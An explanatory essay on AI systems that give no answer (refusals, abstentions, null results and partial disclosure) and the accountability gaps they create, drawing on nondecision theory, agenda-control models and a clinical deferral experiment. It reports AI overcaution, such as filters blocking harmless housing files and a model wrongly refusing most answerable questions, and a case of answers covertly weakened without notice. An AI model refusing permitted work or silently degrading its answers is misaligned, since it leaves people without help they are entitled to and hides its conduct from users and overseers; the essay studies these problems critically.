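# AI systems that govern by declining to answer, and the accountability gap

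## How an AI system that gives no answer can affect a decision

Public authorities, hospitals and companies use AI systems to summarise files, answer questions, score risks and sort applications before anyone makes a decision. Sometimes such a system gives no usable answer: it declines the request, holds back an uncertain prediction, reports that it found nothing, or leaves out part of the material. The institution's routines then determine what happens, and they can settle a case without any official deciding it.

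In an invented example, a woman applies to a city for emergency housing and describes threats from her former partner. A caseworker asks an AI tool to summarise the file and list any missing documents. A safety filter classes the threats as violent content and blocks the request, so the summary box on his screen stays empty. He has forty other files that day and moves on. Without the list, nobody asks her for the payslip she forgot to enclose, and after thirty days the city's software closes the application as incomplete. Because nobody turned her down, she has no rejection letter, and it is hard to say what she would appeal against.

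An AI system's refusal can appear as a blank box in real software. According to *Refusals and fallback*, the AI company Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, when a safety filter stops a request at the outset, the developer's software receives a successful response with no content instead of an error. A separate field marks the response as a refusal, but software that checks only for errors will record it as a completed job. The fields for the refusal's category and explanation can also be empty. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger most of these filters.

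### Four kinds of non-answer

Four kinds of output count as non-answers, and they arise in different parts of a system.

The housing tool produced a refusal, which means that it declined a request because a rule or its training marked the request as one not to fulfil. Whatever determines which requests a system declines is a guardrail. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they also run separate filters that check a request before the model processes it or a reply before the user sees it. The organisation that deploys the model can add written instructions, such as "answer only questions about housing". Routing software, which sends each request to one model or another, can also act as a guardrail. A developer using Claude can have a refused request go automatically to a second model, but for some categories Anthropic recommends no second model and the refusal stands. If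 the second model is overloaded, the original refusal comes back, so the same file might get a summary when demand is low and a blank when it is high.

Some refusals are deflections, in which the system withholds the requested help without saying so, for instance by answering an easier question. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models and classified the responses. In 77% of cases the model replied without doing what the user asked, and in about a tenth of those replies the user had to infer the refusal. In another 2% a filter blocked the request and the user got only an error. Because the prompts were deliberately harmful, these figures show what form refusals take but not how often a caseworker would meet one.

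In abstention, by contrast, a system withholds a prediction or answer because it may be wrong, and leaves the matter to a person. Engineers also call this deferral. Usually, the system estimates how likely its answer is to be right and gives it only if the estimate is above a set level, called a confidence threshold. Developers can also train a model to abstain, for example by replacing its wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know".

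Much of the technical literature uses "abstention" for refusals as well. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, put both into one formula. For a question $x$ and a draft answer $y$, the system computes three scores between 0 and 1: $a(x)$ for whether anyone could answer the question, $c(x,y)$ for the model's confidence, and $h(x,y)$ for whether question and answer accord with human values. The degree of abstention is

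$$r(x,y) = M\big(a(x),\, c(x,y),\, h(x,y)\big)$$

where 1 means that the system withholds everything and 0 that it answers in full. If any score is 0, $r$ is 1; if all three are 1, $r$ is 0. In between, the system's designer chooses the function $M$, which may be a weighted average or a simple cut-off. This is a tidy way to build a system, but it merges two messages that an institution needs to keep apart. Low confidence is a reason for a person to take over the case. A low score on values marks the request as one that perhaps nobody should fulfil. If both reach the caseworker as the same blank, he cannot tell which he has.

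A null result is an output, such as "no match" or "low risk", after which the institution does little or nothing. The system has technically answered, but this section includes null results because of that inaction. They typically come from a scoring cut-off. The system gives each case a score, and somebody has chosen the score below which no action is due. A case that needed action but scored below the cut-off is a false negative. Lowering the cut-off catches more of these cases but raises more false alarms, so setting it means choosing which mistake to prefer.

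Finally, in selective disclosure, the system gives only part of what it has, and may or may not say so. For example, a summary of fifteen letters might cover only twelve. Instructions about length or topic can cause this, as can training or a filter that removes passages from a finished reply. It is probably the hardest of the four to notice, because the user still receives an answer.

### The default outcome

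The default outcome is what happens if the system gives no answer and nobody steps in. In the invented city, it is closure after thirty days. Suppose a neighbouring city uses the same tool with the same filter, but its software sends every file with an empty summary to a senior officer. She opens the woman's file that afternoon, sees that the payslip is missing and telephones. The empty summary does no harm there, and may even help, because an experienced person reads the whole file.

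If each city receives 20,000 applications a year and the tool returns nothing for 1% of them, each has 200 applications without an answer. If officers in the second city read nine in ten of these, 20 go unread there, compared with all 200 in the first city. A test of the tool would give the same result in both places. Wen and colleagues list more than a dozen metrics for abstention. A couple count how many questions a system answers or declines, and most of the others compare its output with what it should have produced. These metrics are reasonable for measuring models, but they don't cover what happened to the person whose question went unanswered.

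Default outcomes can also favour the person concerned. If a benefit continues until an official stops it, and the system fails to flag the case, the person keeps being paid.

Some AI systems are meant for places where no expert can review their results. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its makers tuned it to miss a cancer very rarely, which meant accepting more false alarms. That is the right choice if no one checks further after the program finds no cancer cells. Such programs are meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, so a null result is most likely to be final where the program is most useful. One could demand that an expert confirm each result, but Matthias points out that anyone who had the expert would not need the program.

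Institutions could let matters lapse long before they had software. Political scientists have studied this as nondecision, the suppression of a demand before it reaches a decision, and as agenda control, the power to determine which options reach decision-makers.

### Accountability, and why a non-answer can escape it

The city might still have to answer for the lapsed application, depending on what accountability requires. Many writers on public administration and AI rely on a definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body such as a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on possible consequences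 because without them the actor is merely supplying information. He also holds that transparency alone is not accountability, because published information need not lead any forum to examine it.

In the housing case there may well be a forum, such as a tribunal that hears appeals. The actor is harder to identify, because the caseworker asked a question and got no answer, a contractor connected the tool to the city's software, an AI company built the filter, and some manager chose the thirty days. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. He also describes a way to avoid it, often used by courts, which is to hold the organisation as a whole to account regardless of which official did what. The lack of an identified decider is therefore a real obstacle, but perhaps not the worst one.

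The lack of a recorded decision does more damage. The city has no recorded conduct to explain, because the file contains only an expired deadline. If the tribunal asked, the city could truthfully reply that the application was incomplete. Reasons are missing too. The filter may have given none, as happened in 23% of the refusals that Li and colleagues classified. Even if the tool gave an explanation, it would concern the tool's refusal, while the woman needs to know why the city let her application lapse. The tribunal will probably never ask, because she does not know that there was a blank. Judgement and consequences then never follow, even though no one has blocked them. This is an accountability gap, in which conduct affects people but no one can make anybody explain it or answer for it. Another obstacle is reviewability, the legal question of whether a court may examine a failure to act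 at all.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use Bovens's definition to describe a "public accountability gap", in which citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public agency decided. They trace it to a shift of much of the discretion from caseworkers who met applicants to data analysts and the programmers who turn legislation into software, often at private contractors whose work the public cannot easily inspect. They argue that such gaps can also arise with systems that do not learn, which fits the housing case because the thirty-day rule is ordinary software. But they are describing decisions that an agency took and cannot explain, and a non-answer may not involve a decision at all.

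The better-known "responsibility gap" is a separate problem. Matthias introduced it in the article that contains the cancer example, where he argues that we can justly blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, so for some outcomes nobody had enough control. In one of his examples, a self-adjusting lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses a meeting. The lift's fault is that it does not come, so both gaps can involve inaction. The difference is that Matthias asks whom we may blame, while Bovens asks who must explain. In the invented city, everything was predictable, since the filter's maker had warned that harmless text could trigger it and the city picked its own deadline. People had control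 over what happened but never had to account for how they used it.

### Why designers want systems to decline

Declining can still be the right response, for example when an answer could cause harm. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps without supplying the dangerous part. Its examples of harmful instructions include asking how to self-harm and asking for help with a violent act.

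Another reason for a system to decline to answer is that language models can produce fluent falsehoods. If the housing tool had guessed that the woman's file was complete, the payslip would still have been missing, and the caseworker would have had a reason not to look for it. After an "I don't know", someone may still check. Declining is also appropriate when the work is beyond a system's competence. For example, a risk score developed on adults may mean little for a child, so a system is right to withhold it.

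In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 AI responses, which included true answers, false answers and, for most groups, refusals. Participants liked true answers best and refusals least. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. These results suggest that companies have a commercial incentive to build systems that answer rather than refuse.

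However, a cautious model can refuse too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it gave, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. An institution that relied on such a model would fall back on its default outcome more often than it received an answer.

### Three questions for each case

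The same output can be prudent in one office and very harmful in another, so each case requires asking what the default outcome is, who set the rule that produced the non-answer, and who can find out about it and challenge it.

When an AI system gives no answer, the default outcome depends on the institution's procedures: its deadlines, who receives an unanswered file, and whether a blank looks different on screen from a clean result. Technical documents about the model rarely show what that outcome will be.

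Several parties usually shape the rule that leads an AI system to give no answer. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that company policy sets the aims of a guardrail, whether it is inside the model or in a separate filter. The law may in turn influence company policy. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, raises the concern that regulation may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally but insensitive to the person's situation. The institution that deploys the system then adds its own instructions and cut-offs, sometimes without much thought.

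Even experts can find it difficult to tell when an AI system has withheld help. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had limited the model's help with building advanced AI systems. A user who asked for such help could receive a deliberately weakened answer, which is selective disclosure without notice. Anthropic disclosed the policy in general terms in one paragraph of a 319-page technical document, which said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Its developer guide now lists such requests among those the model openly refuses. The protest worked because the people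 affected read technical documents and had an audience. Even they could object only to the policy, because no user could tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in what a system declines to answer by testing it repeatedly. Dai and colleagues built a tool that regularly prompts models to repeat encyclopaedia text on 421 social issues and records their refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and the tool detected changes that the companies had not announced. It could not establish who had ordered a change or why. An applicant has only her own file and may never learn that the system gave no answer on it. If she does, she has no earlier results to compare it with.

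## Power through nondecisions: air pollution in Gary, Indiana

In the 1960s, American political scientists argued about whether a person or company can exercise power over a matter that nobody makes a decision about. The dispute grew out of Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of local politics in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl assumed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To measure this, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed other people's proposals and whose proposals had failed in each of a series of decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. He considered the people with the largest share of the successes the most influential.

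Dahl found that different people prevailed in different areas and concluded that no single elite ran New Haven. He also thought that almost any dissatisfied group there could find a politician to speak for it. The political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974, expanded in 2005), objects that Dahl looked only at groups that had gained a hearing and never at attempts that failed.

Other researchers can check the results of Dahl's method against documents and newspapers, but the method works only when there are decisions to count. Suppose someone had applied it to air pollution in the steel town of Gary, Indiana, in about 1950, when the air was dirty and the city had not yet acted. U.S. Steel, the town's largest industrial company, would probably have had no wins or losses on the issue, and so no measurable influence over it.

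### Keeping a demand away from the people who decide

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied to Dahl in 1962 with "Two Faces of Power". They accepted that people exercise power by winning open disputes, but argued that people also exercise it by confining politics to questions that are harmless to them. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described what they called a nondecision-making situation, in which dominant values, accepted rules, power relations between groups or the instruments of force stop a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. They also borrowed the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" to describe how any form of political organisation lets some conflicts in and keeps others out.

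One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values prevailed there, that few of the leaders were professionals and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. Bachrach and Baratz admit that staying quiet was a decision, but nobody else decided, or needed to decide, anything about the schools' complaints.

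Bachrach and Baratz's *Power and Poverty* (1970), which Lukes quotes at length, lists the points at which a demand can fail. People may never voice it, it may stay hidden, or someone may block it before it reaches the body that could decide. If it gets that far, officials can still undermine it while they carry out the policy. The invented housing application that lapsed after a blank AI summary failed late in this sequence, since the woman had already stated her need and sent it to the right office.

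Bachrach and Baratz might not have called that lapse a nondecision. In their 1970 book, a nondecision has to thwart a challenge to the values or interests of the decision-maker, and one application for a room poses no such challenge. The case would be much closer to what they had in mind if the filter had blanked the files of most applicants who reported violence, and the council had therefore never had to discuss whether the city had enough refuges. A claim on the budget would then have disappeared before anyone could raise it.

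Their definition also changed over time. In 1963 they separated nondecision-making from deciding not to act, and held that the mobilization of bias could be enough to suppress an issue. Critics answered that nobody can verify something that does not happen. By 1970 Bachrach and Baratz were treating nondecisions as a kind of decision, which a researcher could observe, even if the people making them were unaware of the challengers they shut out. Lukes thinks they conceded too much, since an unconscious decision looks like a contradiction in terms. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the word covers both covert control by particular people and a general bias that nobody directs.

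Debnam's distinction is useful for AI systems. A company that quietly instructs its model to avoid a subject exercises covert control. A safety filter that blocks a housing file because it contains a threat is closer to undirected bias.

### Two steel towns and thirteen years

Matthew Crenson tried to show a nondecision at work in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population could fully account for the differences between cities. He then compared Gary with neighbouring East Chicago, Indiana, which was equally polluted and had a similar population. By Lukes's account, East Chicago took action in 1949 and Gary only in 1962.

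Crenson attributes the thirteen-year gap to differences between the two towns. U.S. Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the company. Gary also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies, and it had no strong party organisation when it passed its ordinance.

U.S. Steel appeared to do very little about the issue. For a long time nobody raised it, because people expected the company to object. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only the bills that Congress will accept. All of them pass, but that does not show that the president has power over Congress. In Gary, potential reformers anticipated the company's reaction, so it did not have to threaten them or even speak.

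Later, activists did raise the issue, and for some years they got nowhere. One of them recalled that company executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight", he said, something might have come of it. An open refusal would have given the activists an opponent to campaign against. The issue finally came up for decision largely because the state or federal government might otherwise step in. U.S. Steel then influenced the content of the ordinance without, in Crenson's words, "taking any action on it".

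An official from the same region later described companies applying pressure more openly. In 1969 Carl Weigand, acting chief of air pollution control, was dealing with a smelting plant owned by another company, Federated Metals. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), he said that a company sometimes had only to telephone a councillor or city hall and mention that it could move the operation, and the pollution rules would go unenforced. Because these companies made a call, his account does not confirm Crenson's claim that reputation alone was enough, but it suggests that officials in a steel town may have been afraid of companies leaving.

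Crenson also had a reason to expect silence on air pollution in particular. Clean air is a collective good that benefits everyone a little, but a few companies pay for it. Those companies therefore resist hard, while the many supporters are lukewarm. Party leaders who trade in specific favours also gain little from clean air.

Comparing Gary with East Chicago cannot establish what delayed action in Gary, because either the towns' different industries or their different parties might explain it. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge, because the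 party would use it to bargain for industrial influence. This does not fit easily with Gary, which acted late despite having both a dominant company and a strong party. The evidence that the company's reputation delayed action is more consistent than the evidence that the party did.

Lukes argues that to claim from these facts that a party had power, a researcher has to show that people would have acted differently if that party had behaved differently, and identify the mechanism by which it prevented them from doing so. East Chicago supports the first point, since similar people with similar air did act there. The mechanism is the company's reputation, together with its evasiveness once activists approached it.

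The argument is probably weakest on jobs. Lukes considers it more than plausible that Gary's citizens would rather not have been poisoned, but he assumes that cleaner air did not have to mean unemployment. If many residents believed that it did, some may have reluctantly stayed silent to protect their wages. One could reply that a company on which a whole town depends has power over that choice. Even so, the comparison between the towns can't fully show whether people were afraid to raise the issue or weighed it up and let it go.

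### Whether anyone can study what did not happen

Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, thought research on non-events faced insurmountable obstacles. For every event that occurs, he argued, there are infinitely many that do not, so somebody has to choose which of them matter. He would accept studying outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. But he objected to letting outside observers pick outcomes that residents had never asked for, because the observers' politics would then decide the findings. Raymond Wolfinger added that when a theory predicts that poor residents will demand some reform and they don't, the theorist can conclude that someone used power to stop them, but the theory may instead be wrong.

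Bachrach and Baratz conceded that nobody can observe a nondecision directly, but held that a researcher can observe the grievance and the values and procedures that suppress it. Lukes adds that difficulty in detecting power does not mean nobody exercised it.

Crenson's comparison is a more convincing answer, because he chose an ordinance that the town next door had passed rather than picking a non-event from an infinity of possibilities. In the later years Gary also partly met Polsby's own standard, since it had activists who wanted the ordinance and could not get it, though whether they were a "significant number" is debatable. Wolfinger's problem is harder to answer. The comparison makes it less likely that the theory was simply wrong about what people want, but only to the extent that the two populations were alike.

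Part of this comparison is easy with an AI tool. An engineer with access to the system can run the same housing file with the filter on and off, and see what summary the caseworker would have received. It is harder to learn whether that summary would have led someone to telephone the applicant. For that, the city would need something like Crenson's second town, such as another office with different software or a period before the filter was in use.

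### Power over what people want

Lukes thinks Dahl and his critics, Bachrach and Baratz, made the same mistake. Dahl looked for conflict between stated preferences. Bachrach and Baratz also looked for hidden grievances, but if they found none, they presumed that people agreed with the existing arrangements. Lukes argues that the supreme exercise of power may be to shape people's perceptions and wants so that they never have a grievance. He calls this the third dimension of power. The first two are winning open disputes and controlling which disputes arise.

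On this view, what the powerful want can conflict with what Lukes calls the "real interests" of those they dominate, even if nobody feels the conflict. The phrase drew much criticism because it seems to let a theorist tell people what they ought to want. Lukes answers that identifying these interests is up to the people concerned, when they can choose independently of the power in question. Evidence can come from how they act when control loosens or a way out appears. One of his examples is the Indian caste system, which outsiders have sometimes thought rests on shared values. He points to mass conversions by Untouchables, at various times, to religions that preached equality. He admits that such evidence is never conclusive.

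Gary falls between suppressing a grievance and preventing one. Some residents clearly minded the smoke, but Crenson also argued that local institutions can influence what residents choose to care about. He found that dirty air tended to receive little attention where industrial development was a topic of concern. AI systems could have a similar effect. A person whom a chatbot has turned away several times may stop asking that kind of question, and the logs would then contain fewer refusals. This is a guess, but counting refusals would not detect such an effect.

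### Whether a nondecision needs an intention

U.S. Steel's executives may or may not have wanted to keep smoke off Gary's agenda. Lukes thinks their intentions are not essential, because people can exercise power through inaction and without knowing its effects. He suggests that people have even more power if they can get the result they want without acting. But he limits this to people who could have acted differently and could have found out the effects of their conduct, because saying that they exercised power means holding them at least partly responsible.

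He illustrates the limit with two industries. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine has power over its customers even if its managers do not know of the danger, because they could have taken steps to find out. Cigarette companies did not have that power over smokers before anyone thought smoking might be harmful.

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward considers this test too narrow. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she argues that the sharp line Lukes draws between power and structural constraint leaves out many serious and unequal limits on freedom. She would judge an arrangement by how much the people it affects can help reshape it. She and Lukes debated the question in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008).

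Hayward's main example there is American housing. Until the early 1960s the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new homes, and less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African-Americans. The officials who designed that programme exercised power by any definition. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way. But the programme had created segregated suburbs full of homeowners who wanted to protect their property values, and in doing so they continued to restrict where poorer and black families could live. Most of them didn't intend this, and no single owner could have changed the pattern. Hayward still calls it power, because people created the arrangement and could change it.

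Lukes replies that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, senior federal officials said that the constitution had prevented them from acting. Yet a sheriff in Michigan sent help without a formal request, although his governor had asked him to wait. People therefore dispute where constraint ends and choice begins, and those who failed to act have a reason to place the boundary where it excuses them. Keith Dowding's reply to the exchange, *Agency and structure* (2008), treats the choice between the language of agency and the language of structure as depending on the question and on whom the speaker wants to hold responsible.

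An AI filter has no stake in whether an applicant gets a room. Her application therefore can't challenge its interests, and on the 1970 definition the filter can't make a nondecision of its own. Lukes's test is whether the people around the filter could have found out that such cases would fail. The AI company may want to avoid embarrassing or dangerous output, and the city saves money on each application that lapses, but neither has to want this woman's case to fail. In the housing example the failure was predictable, and the city could have tried the tool on old files, so they are in the same position as the drug company.

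The test gives a different result if a model begins to decline some kind of request for reasons its developers could not have discovered in advance. Lukes would not describe the early failures as an exercise of power. Once complaints arrive, the developers can investigate, so ignorance no longer excuses them. For the early failures, Hayward's approach seems more useful, because it allows one to criticise and change an arrangement without first finding someone who ought to have known.

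Anticipated reactions can also affect how a developer builds a system. A company that expects trouble from regulators or newspapers may train its model to decline more requests than any of them has asked it to. If so, an investigator would find no instruction from the regulator to decline those requests, much as Crenson found few acts by U.S. Steel. Unlike the residents of Gary, who knew which company would object to a smoke ordinance, an applicant for housing may not know that a filter exists, let alone whose reaction its makers were worried about.

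### Gatekeepers and setters

Economists and political scientists have also used formal models of agenda control to show how much someone can influence a vote without a majority. For example, a council might have to decide how strictly to limit factory smoke, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the strictest possible). Each member has a preferred point and likes an option less the further it is from that point, in either direction. The current rule, or status quo, is at 20. The median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, prefers 60.

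If members can propose anything, the council ends up at 60, because the median member and everyone above would vote for 60 over any lower number, and the median member and everyone below would vote for it over any higher one. The result can change if there is a gatekeeper, such as the chair of a committee that has to release a proposal before the council can consider it. Suppose she prefers 30. If she releases a proposal, the council will amend it to 60, which is 30 points from what she wants. If she doesn't, the rule stays at 20, only 10 points away. So she releases nothing, although a majority would prefer 60. She would release a proposal only if her preferred point were above 40, halfway between 20 and 60.

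She and the majority would both prefer 30 to 20, but she can't offer them 30 because once the gate is open, nothing stops them from moving to 60.

A setter has more power than a gatekeeper, because he can make an offer that nobody may amend. Romer and Rosenthal, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), modelled a school superintendent or similar official who proposes a budget to the voters. They can accept it or fall back on a level fixed by law. On the council's scale, the status quo of 20 is 40 points below the median member's ideal, so that member will accept anything up to 40 points above it as well. More generally, with a status quo $q$ below the median's ideal $m$, a proposal $x$ passes if

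$$q \le x \le 2m - q$$

which here means anything from 20 to 100. A setter who wants 90 proposes 90, and it passes, because 90 is 30 points from the median's ideal and the status quo is 40. The same council with the same members can therefore end up at 20, 60 or 90, depending only on who controls the agenda and how.

If the status quo is 50 instead of 20, the median member accepts only proposals from 50 to 70, so a setter who wants 90 has to settle for 70. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that the worse the status quo is for the voters, the more the setter can extract from them. They assume that the setter wants the largest possible budget, reasoning that such officials often sincerely believe in their service and may also enjoy running a big agency.

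A change in Oregon's school budget rules offered a test. School districts there needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal maximum, which the state calculated from each district's spending in 1916 plus 6% a year. If voters said no, the district fell back to that maximum, which in many districts was very low or even zero. From 1987 to 1990 a new rule guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars after a rejection. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the ability of the setters, who proposed the budgets, to use the fallback as a threat. The setters kept the right to make the proposal, but had less power because the state had changed what happened when voters rejected it.

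Control over the order of votes can matter too. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the chair puts B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If the chair starts with A against B, C wins in the end, and if the chair starts with C against A, B does. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a more general result for choices that involve two or more dimensions, such as how strict a rule is and who pays for it. If people vote for the option they prefer in each pair, and no option beats or ties with every other, a person who controls the order of votes can lead a majority from any starting point to any result.

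### Where an AI system does not fit the models

Unlike the gatekeeper, who compares two results and picks the one she prefers, a safety filter responds to features of the text. It may block a proposal that the filter's maker, the city and the applicant would all have welcomed. The filter's designers may prefer some results to others, but they write one rule for a vast number of cases and do not know the status quo in each. For those waiting outside the gate, the outcome is the same. If the gate stays shut, the status quo remains at 20, and whoever benefits from that gains, even if no one planned it.

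The model also assumes that the gatekeeper has a monopoly and that everyone knows when the gatekeeper is blocking something. An AI tool's monopoly is weak, because a caseworker can usually read the file himself or try another tool, but he will do so only if he notices the blank and has the time. The council members in the example know what their committee chair is doing and could vote to change the rules, but perhaps nobody in the housing office knows that there is anything to change. This is probably the more serious departure from the model.

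The setter model fits best where an AI system offers a single draft or recommendation. An official can accept it or do the work from scratch, which is his status quo. With forty other files on his desk, that is a bad option, so he may accept a draft quite far from what he would have written. Unlike a school superintendent, the system need not have goals, and it may have no information about what the official would accept. He can also ask for a second draft, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters could not do. But their voters knew exactly what was on offer, while an official who has not read the file may be unable to tell a 90 from a 60. If Oregon is any guide, the city could make him less dependent on the draft by giving him enough time to read the file, so that he could realistically turn the draft down.

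## Clinicians who are told that the model defers to them

The blank in the invented housing office did harm partly because the caseworker did not know what it meant. A better tool would have displayed a message that it had no answer and that he had to decide the case. Some medical researchers regard this kind of handover as an important safety measure. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 hospital clinicians. When the clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them, they left more conditions untreated than they had with no AI.

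### Trading coverage against error

Engineers call it selective prediction when a model abstains on every case below a confidence threshold. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for an abstention, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer when the expected penalty for answering, $1-p$, is no more than $c$. With $c = 0.2$, it answers whenever it is at least 80% confident.

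Two measures describe the result, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives their standard form. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the model answers case $x$ and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases answered, and risk is the average loss on those cases alone:

$$\phi = P[s(x)=1] \qquad\qquad R = E[\ell(f(x),y) \mid s(x)=1]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the truth, and $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R$ is the error rate on the cases the model answers.

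Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays. It is at least 95% confident about 600 of them and gets 12 of those wrong. It is between 80% and 95% confident about another 250 and gets 25 wrong. It is less than 80% confident about the last 150 and gets 48 wrong.

| Threshold | X-rays answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 85 | 8.5% |
| 80% | 850 | 85% | 37 | 4.4% |
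| 95% | 600 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

Real models behave in much the same way. As *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts, Geifman and El-Yaniv got an image classifier's error down to 2% in 2017 by letting it answer only 60% of a standard test. (They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.)

The table leaves out what happens to the other X-rays. If a doctor reads the 150 below the 80% threshold and gets 80% of them right, she makes 30 mistakes. Together with the model's 37 that makes 67, compared with 85 if the model had answered everything. In general, the error rate of the two together is

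$$E = \phi R + (1-\phi)(1-h)$$

where $h$ is the person's accuracy on the cases that the model passes on. A lot depends on $h$. If it fell from 80% to 68%, the doctor would make 48 mistakes, the total would be back at 85, and the threshold would have achieved nothing.

Developers usually estimate $h$ from old records of people judging the same cases without any AI, then simulate the team. This assumes that people who are told a model has abstained decide as they would have without a model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that most earlier work either made this assumption or treated people as always picking the option with the best expected result.

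Chow's $c$ contains the same hidden assumption, since the penalty for abstaining depends on what people do next, and sometimes they do nothing. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that in research on deferral a human expert usually takes over, whereas in its own setting abstaining often means applying a default ranking or not carrying out an automated intervention.

### Why hide a prediction at all

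If a hospital shows clinicians every prediction, they may not ignore the bad ones, because people tend to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms. In 12 of 40 cases, the AI's suggested rating was deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to about 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

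Some of this may have little to do with machines. In another experiment described there, by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. Something similar may affect police officers in Spain, who seldom change the risk scores they get from a system called VioGén. An obvious remedy is to hide the predictions most likely to mislead, provided that the person then decides as they would have without the system.

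### The experiment

Jabbour and colleagues built their test from the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure (dangerous shortness of breath) at a large teaching hospital. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. Each has its own standard treatment, so a clinician must decide separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true diagnoses.

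The clinicians worked in hospitals across nine American states. Each read nine cases online, with the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, a model trained on X-rays and patient data gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The remaining 134 saw most of the scores, but read "the model **defers** to you" in place of the others.

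The researchers decided in advance which scores to hide. Of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), they chose 28, spread across 23 patients. Nearly all of the 28 were wrong, but the researchers included a few correct ones because no real system would spot errors perfectly. For one patient, a clinician might see a high score for pneumonia, a low one for COPD, and the message next to heart failure.

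Clinicians in the deferral group had to choose the correct explanation of the message from three options before they could continue. The correct one was that the tool "may or may not believe" the patient had the condition and was giving no input, and that the clinician should judge alone. The other two were that the tool believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not.

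These were the results for the 28 conditions:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment, did not get it) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (got treatment without needing it) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

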